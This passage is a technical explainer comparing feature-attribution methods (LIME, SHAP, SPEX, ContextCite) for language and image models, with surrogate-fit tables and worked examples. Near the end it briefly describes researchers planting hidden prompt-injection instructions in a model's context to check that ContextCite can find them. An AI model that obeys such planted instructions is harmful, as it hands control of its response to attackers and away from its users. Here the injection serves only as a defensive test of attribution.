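| never | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| fails | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| impress | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The linear surrogate captures the positive effect of "impress", which accounts for a third of the variance, but misses that the two negative words cancel each other. Adding a term for that pair would raise $R^2$ to two thirds, and also adding the three-word term would make the fit exact. The Shapley values include a share of the three-word term, so "never" and "fails" come out as mildly positive. Kang and colleagues report the same odd result on the full sentence for marginal methods, which score each word separately.

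A surrogate built from Shapley values has to match the model on the full input and on the empty one, so it can predict badly when only some features are present. In this example its $R^2$ is −0.11, meaning it predicts worse than always guessing the average output.

### Sparse interactions in language models

Kang and colleagues measured how much of this structure two trained language models contain. The first was DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews. They explained its logit for "positive" on 160 texts, mostly film reviews. The second was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about three billion parameters, which they ran on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. HotpotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. DROP questions need counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, and the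 features were words. For both datasets, the output they explained was a measure of how likely the model was to give its original answer.

A program can't list every interaction in a long text, so their method, SPEX, searches for the large coefficients. It chooses structured sets of 256 masks, from which it can compute sums of coefficients but no single coefficient. It then alters every mask in a set by the same pattern, which flips the sign of some coefficients and leaves the others alone. If one coefficient dominates a sum, its signs under several such patterns reveal which features it belongs to, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. The program subtracts that coefficient and searches again. The search took between 16,128 and 43,008 masks per input, depending on length. Kang and colleagues then computed $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks for each input:

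| Task | Features in the input | LIME | SHAP | SPEX | Coefficients in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 words | 0.66 | −1.17 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 words | 0.62 | −6.77 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 | 73 |
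| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | −0.23 | 0.55 | 36 |

LIME's linear surrogate explains most of the variation in sentiment and between a quarter and just over half of it in question answering. Sampling error accounts for very little of the shortfall. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, the linear fit used at least 35,000 masks, and estimating one coefficient per word from that many masks lowers $R^2$ by less than one percentage point. LIME's weighting doesn't explain the shortfall either, because an equally weighted fit also reached an $R^2$ of 0.62. The remaining 38% of the variation comes from interactions. SHAP's negative values have the same cause as in the toy example, and Kang and colleagues consider them unsurprising because Shapley values only have to add up to the right total.

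These results support the idea that a few interactions explain much of the variation. In the longest reviews, SPEX reached 0.71 with 82 coefficients, while a linear fit with one coefficient for every word reached 0.59. SPEX still left 29% of the variation unexplained. It also found fewer coefficients in longer reviews even as its fit got worse, which suggests that it missed some interactions or that the rest of the variation is spread over many tiny ones. The perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because an input with eight words has only 256 masks, so a program could try them all.

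On the short HotpotQA inputs, interactions among as many as four sentences improved the surrogate's fit. Adding pairs of sentences raised $R^2$ from 0.38 to 0.63, adding triples raised it to 0.77, and adding sets of four raised it to 0.84. This is consistent with the dataset, whose questions require the model to combine sentences.

Butler and colleagues found a regularity that makes the search cheaper. They listed the largest coefficients and asked how often, for an interaction on the list, the sets with one feature fewer were on the list too. On sentiment analysis and image captioning, the average share was above 80%. In the toy example it is 58%, because the pair "never" and "fails" matters although neither word has an effect of its own. Real interactions mostly involve features that also matter in smaller groups. This is mildly good news for LIME, since a feature with a strong interaction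 will then often have a single-feature effect that LIME can detect. (Butler and colleagues measured this on functions that SPEX had already reconstructed with an $R^2$ above 0.9, so it may not hold where the reconstruction fails.)

ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and computes the coefficients from the trees. Trees split on one feature at a time, so they find interactions more easily when the individual features also have effects. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for an equally good fit, and it fitted the outputs roughly 15 to 25% better than a sparse linear surrogate. On both sentiment and captioned images, about 200 coefficients fitted as well as the full set from the trees. The trees performed badly in simulations where interactions appeared without effects from smaller subsets of the same features, as in the toy example.

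The image experiment used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture and a caption match. Each of the 50 examples had 60 to 85 features, of which 48 were image patches and the rest were caption words. ProxySPEX again fitted better than the linear surrogate. Because the features included both patches and words, this result doesn't show how additive an ordinary image classifier is. The closest evidence for classifiers comes from Gaudel and colleagues' tests on AlexNet and VGG16, where LIME's surrogate accounted for little more than half of the variation.

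### When a linear surrogate is enough

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable view of linear surrogates in *ContextCite*, which aimed to identify the sentences in a supplied text that led a language model to make a particular statement. They deleted random subsets of sentences, recorded the model's probability of making the statement, converted it to a logit, and fitted a linear function with LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero.

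In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences and the fit used only 32 random deletions. Ordinary least squares can't determine 99 numbers from 32 outputs. But if only two sentences matter, there are 4,753 possible pairs, and 32 random deletions are enough to tell them apart when the noise is small. Two sentences did account for most of this response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

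The ContextCite experiments repeated the procedure with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. With 32 deletions, the surrogate matched or outperformed methods based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity or removing one sentence at a time, both at ranking the effects of random deletions and at finding influential sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) later used the same sparse fit for individual tokens. It cites the ContextCite results as its evidence that models often rely on few sources.

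ContextCite and SPEX both used HotpotQA, but with different models. ContextCite explains one sentence of the answer at a time, whereas SPEX explains the whole answer, which may draw on more of the text. ContextCite deletes sentences, and SPEX replaces their contents with a token for unknown words. Their measures of success also differ. For a least-squares fit, an $R^2$ of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and actual outputs, so a surrogate can rank deletions fairly well and still miss more than half of the variation.

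The logit scale also helps. Suppose a statement has a logit of −6 without either of two source sentences, and each sentence adds 5, so the sentences don't interact on this scale. The probabilities are 0.002 with neither sentence, 0.27 with one and 0.98 with both, so the sentences do interact on the probability scale, which LIME usually explains. This interaction worsens the overall fit only slightly, since a linear function of the sentences still has an $R^2$ of 0.91. It has a larger effect on the individual scores. LIME would give each sentence 0.49, but deleting either one from the full text lowers the probability by 0.71.

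The measured fits also give an estimate of LIME's sampling error on a real network, because that error depends on the size of the residual. An $R^2$ of 0.62 means that the residual's standard deviation is about 0.62 times the output's. For a review of 400 words and 1,000 coin-toss copies, each word's score then has a standard error of about 5% of the output's standard deviation, including the effect of fitting 400 coefficients. The typical word's score is about 8% of the output's standard deviation, so many scores are hard to distinguish from noise. With 5,000 copies, the standard error falls to about 2%.

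### What random masks leave out

These $R^2$ values all measure performance on random masks, which nearly always keep about half of a long text. A surrogate can do well on 10,000 such masks without being tested on a text with only one word removed.

A linear surrogate can therefore have a high $R^2$ and still miss a detector that needs many features. Suppose the output is 1 if the word "excellent" is present, plus another 1 if ten other particular words are all present. On random masks, a linear surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.996, although it gives almost no weight to the ten words. Yet masking any one of them in the complete text lowers the output by 1, the same as masking "excellent".

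Two of the studies also tested their explanations on inputs closer to the complete one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed only the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. Removing the sentences ContextCite chose lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by most alternative methods. They also had Llama-3-8B answer questions again from only the highest-scoring sentences, and its answers improved on both datasets. Part of this gain may come from the shorter text, but the answers could hardly have improved if the surrogate had scored the sentences Llama needed too low to be kept.

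In a smaller test, Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is already moving away from the people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 trials. SPEX gave negative single-word effects to many words in the last sentence, a remark about physical strain. SHAP gave negative scores mainly to "pulling" and "lever" and positive scores to the words around them. Deleting the last sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. The edited prompt is ordinary English, so an explanation computed from masked text correctly predicted the effect of a normal edit, though only for one prompt.

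### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

DistilBERT's sentiment training data did not include reviews with half the words blank. An accurate summary of the model's outputs on such reviews may therefore provide little information about how it handles ordinary ones. Critics had long raised this problem before Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried to state it precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

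Hooker and colleagues argued earlier that nobody can tell whether a network's performance drops because it lost information or because the input looks strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained network there is no such ambiguity, because replacing the features is what changed the output. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data. On inputs unlike the data, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights, because training never corrected the network there.

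Their example is a BERT model, an earlier model in the same family as DistilBERT, that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking a word replaces it with a special mask token that never appears in the training data. LIME's score for the word "fine" would be the output for "fine" minus the output for that token. Suppose two training runs both give "fine" a probability of 0.8 of being positive, and agree on every other word in the dictionary. If the first run happens to give the mask token 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the scores are 0.3 and −0.1. Both scores correctly describe the effect of masking, but the difference between them has nothing to do with what either network learned about words.

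How serious this problem is depends on the replacement value. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, including deleting them, inserting a mask token and averaging over plausible substitutes, and found that some disturbed the networks less than others. For images, the replacement colour can matter a great deal, as the ResNet-50 results in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* showed. The studies of sparse interactions don't settle the question, because each uses a different replacement and so measures a slightly different function. SPEX uses unknown-word tokens for text, ProxySPEX zeroes patches of images, and ContextCite deletes sentences outright. The problem is probably smallest for ContextCite, since a text with some sentences missing still consists of normal sentences.

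Hase and colleagues found that changing the training worked much better than changing the replacement. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Networks trained this way were far more robust to masked inputs, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. This is a good option for a developer who plans to explain a network later, but it doesn't help explain an existing network, because retraining produces a different one. More generally, a model can behave differently on real inputs than on the sampler's altered copies, and drawing more copies won't reveal the difference.

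In the same paper, Hase and colleagues tested how well explanation methods pick out a small set of important words, using two transformers and six text datasets. They scored each set by how confident the network stayed when all the other words were removed, or by how much confidence it lost when the set was removed. As a baseline, they tried random sets and kept the best one. With equal computing budgets, neither LIME nor integrated gradients consistently beat this baseline, and only the paper's own search method did. LIME doesn't optimise either measure directly, and when words interact, the words with the highest separate scores may not form the best set. Still, a user who wants a short list of words that justify a prediction could do about as well on some datasets by testing random sets.

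### Networks with known irrelevant words

Explanations are hard to test because nobody usually knows what the network really uses. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using two-stage networks. The first stage selects some words from a text, and the second predicts a rating from those words alone. The paper uses three such networks, trained on about 100,000 beer reviews to rate appearance, aroma and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. These are small recurrent networks that predate large language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the problem they reveal doesn't depend on the architecture.

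An unselected word could still affect the rating by influencing which other words the first stage selects. To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words back into the network and kept a review only if the network selected all of them again. They call a selected word clearly relevant if dropping it from the selection changes the rating by at least 0.1, and they kept only reviews with at least one such word. The two filters left roughly 12 to 23% of the reviews. An explanation makes an error if it ranks any unselected word above a clearly relevant one.

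| Rating | Unselected word ranked first: LIME | Same: SHAP | At least one error: LIME | Same: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 4.2% | 4.7% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Aroma | 14.8% | 4.2% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Palate | 2.9% | 2.7% | 13.9% | 9.2% |

The networks selected between 9 and 17 words on average from reviews of roughly 140 words, so a random ranking would put an unselected word first about nine times in ten. LIME and SHAP did far better, but in about one in seven reviews in the aroma test, LIME's top-ranked word was still one the network had ignored.

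Sampling error could explain some of these mistakes. With 5,000 copies and a rating between 0 and 1, a LIME score for text has a standard error of at most about 0.02. The largest error among 120 irrelevant words would then typically be around 0.05, enough for one of them to overtake a relevant word with a small score. In the aroma test, though, LIME placed an average of 12.7 unselected words ahead of some clearly relevant word. Only 32% of the reviews had any error, so the average among those reviews was about 40 words. Sampling error alone can't push a word with a large score that far down. The relevant word's score must be close to zero even in the limit of infinitely many copies, although removing the word from the selection changes the rating by 0.1 or more.

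An example from the same paper shows how the limit can produce such errors. A model gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. In the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model uses "very" and "good" and ignores "nice". The exact Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". LIME with coin-toss masks and equal weights has almost the same limits, at 0.43, 0.38 and 0.13. This review would pass both filters, and the test would count the high rank of "nice" as an error, although sampling error doesn't cause it. "Nice" gets its score from masked copies where "very" or "good" is missing. It has no effect on the complete review, but it isn't covered by the theorem for tables, which requires the model to ignore the feature everywhere.

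Correlations between words in real reviews can affect LIME's limit only through the network's training. In one palate review, both LIME and SHAP put "mouthfeel" and "lacing" in the top two places, though the network had selected neither. A network trained on beer reviews may well have learned to use "mouthfeel" when better evidence is missing, as it often is in masked copies. Camburu and colleagues didn't test this account. Running LIME with more and more copies would separate sampling error from errors in the limit.

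Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that their test suits methods for finding the words a model used on one input, whereas LIME and SHAP average over many altered inputs. The error rates show how often a reader would be wrong to assume that the network used the top word, but they are not evidence that either method fails at its own task.

### Planted signals and readable explanations

Researchers can also test an explanation method by planting a cause that it should find. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into the text given to a language model, like those attackers use to control its response. When an instruction succeeded, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that the method works in an easy case, where one passage determines the whole response and a sparse linear surrogate fits well.

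Camburu and colleagues accept that explanations can expose a catastrophic bias, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on email headers, but consider it an open question whether they can expose a milder one. An earlier sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues tests only whether randomising the network or its training data changes the explanation. A method can pass that check and still miss a spurious signal. Günther and colleagues write that local explanations have proved difficult to use even for debugging models, citing a later study by Adebayo and colleagues from 2020.

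Some trained networks seem easier to explain. Günther and colleagues point to image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. The gradients of these classifiers often show shapes that people recognise, whereas those of ordinary classifiers tend to look like noise. Serrurier and colleagues (2023) argue that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 also have desirable explanations. These observations agree with the theorem that gradients become informative when a network's slopes can't change too fast.

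A readable explanation can still be wrong. For the palate review, a third method, L2X, chose "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" as the most important words. It left the only clearly relevant word, "gorgeous", out of its top 13. A person who assumed the network judged beer sensibly might still have accepted that list.
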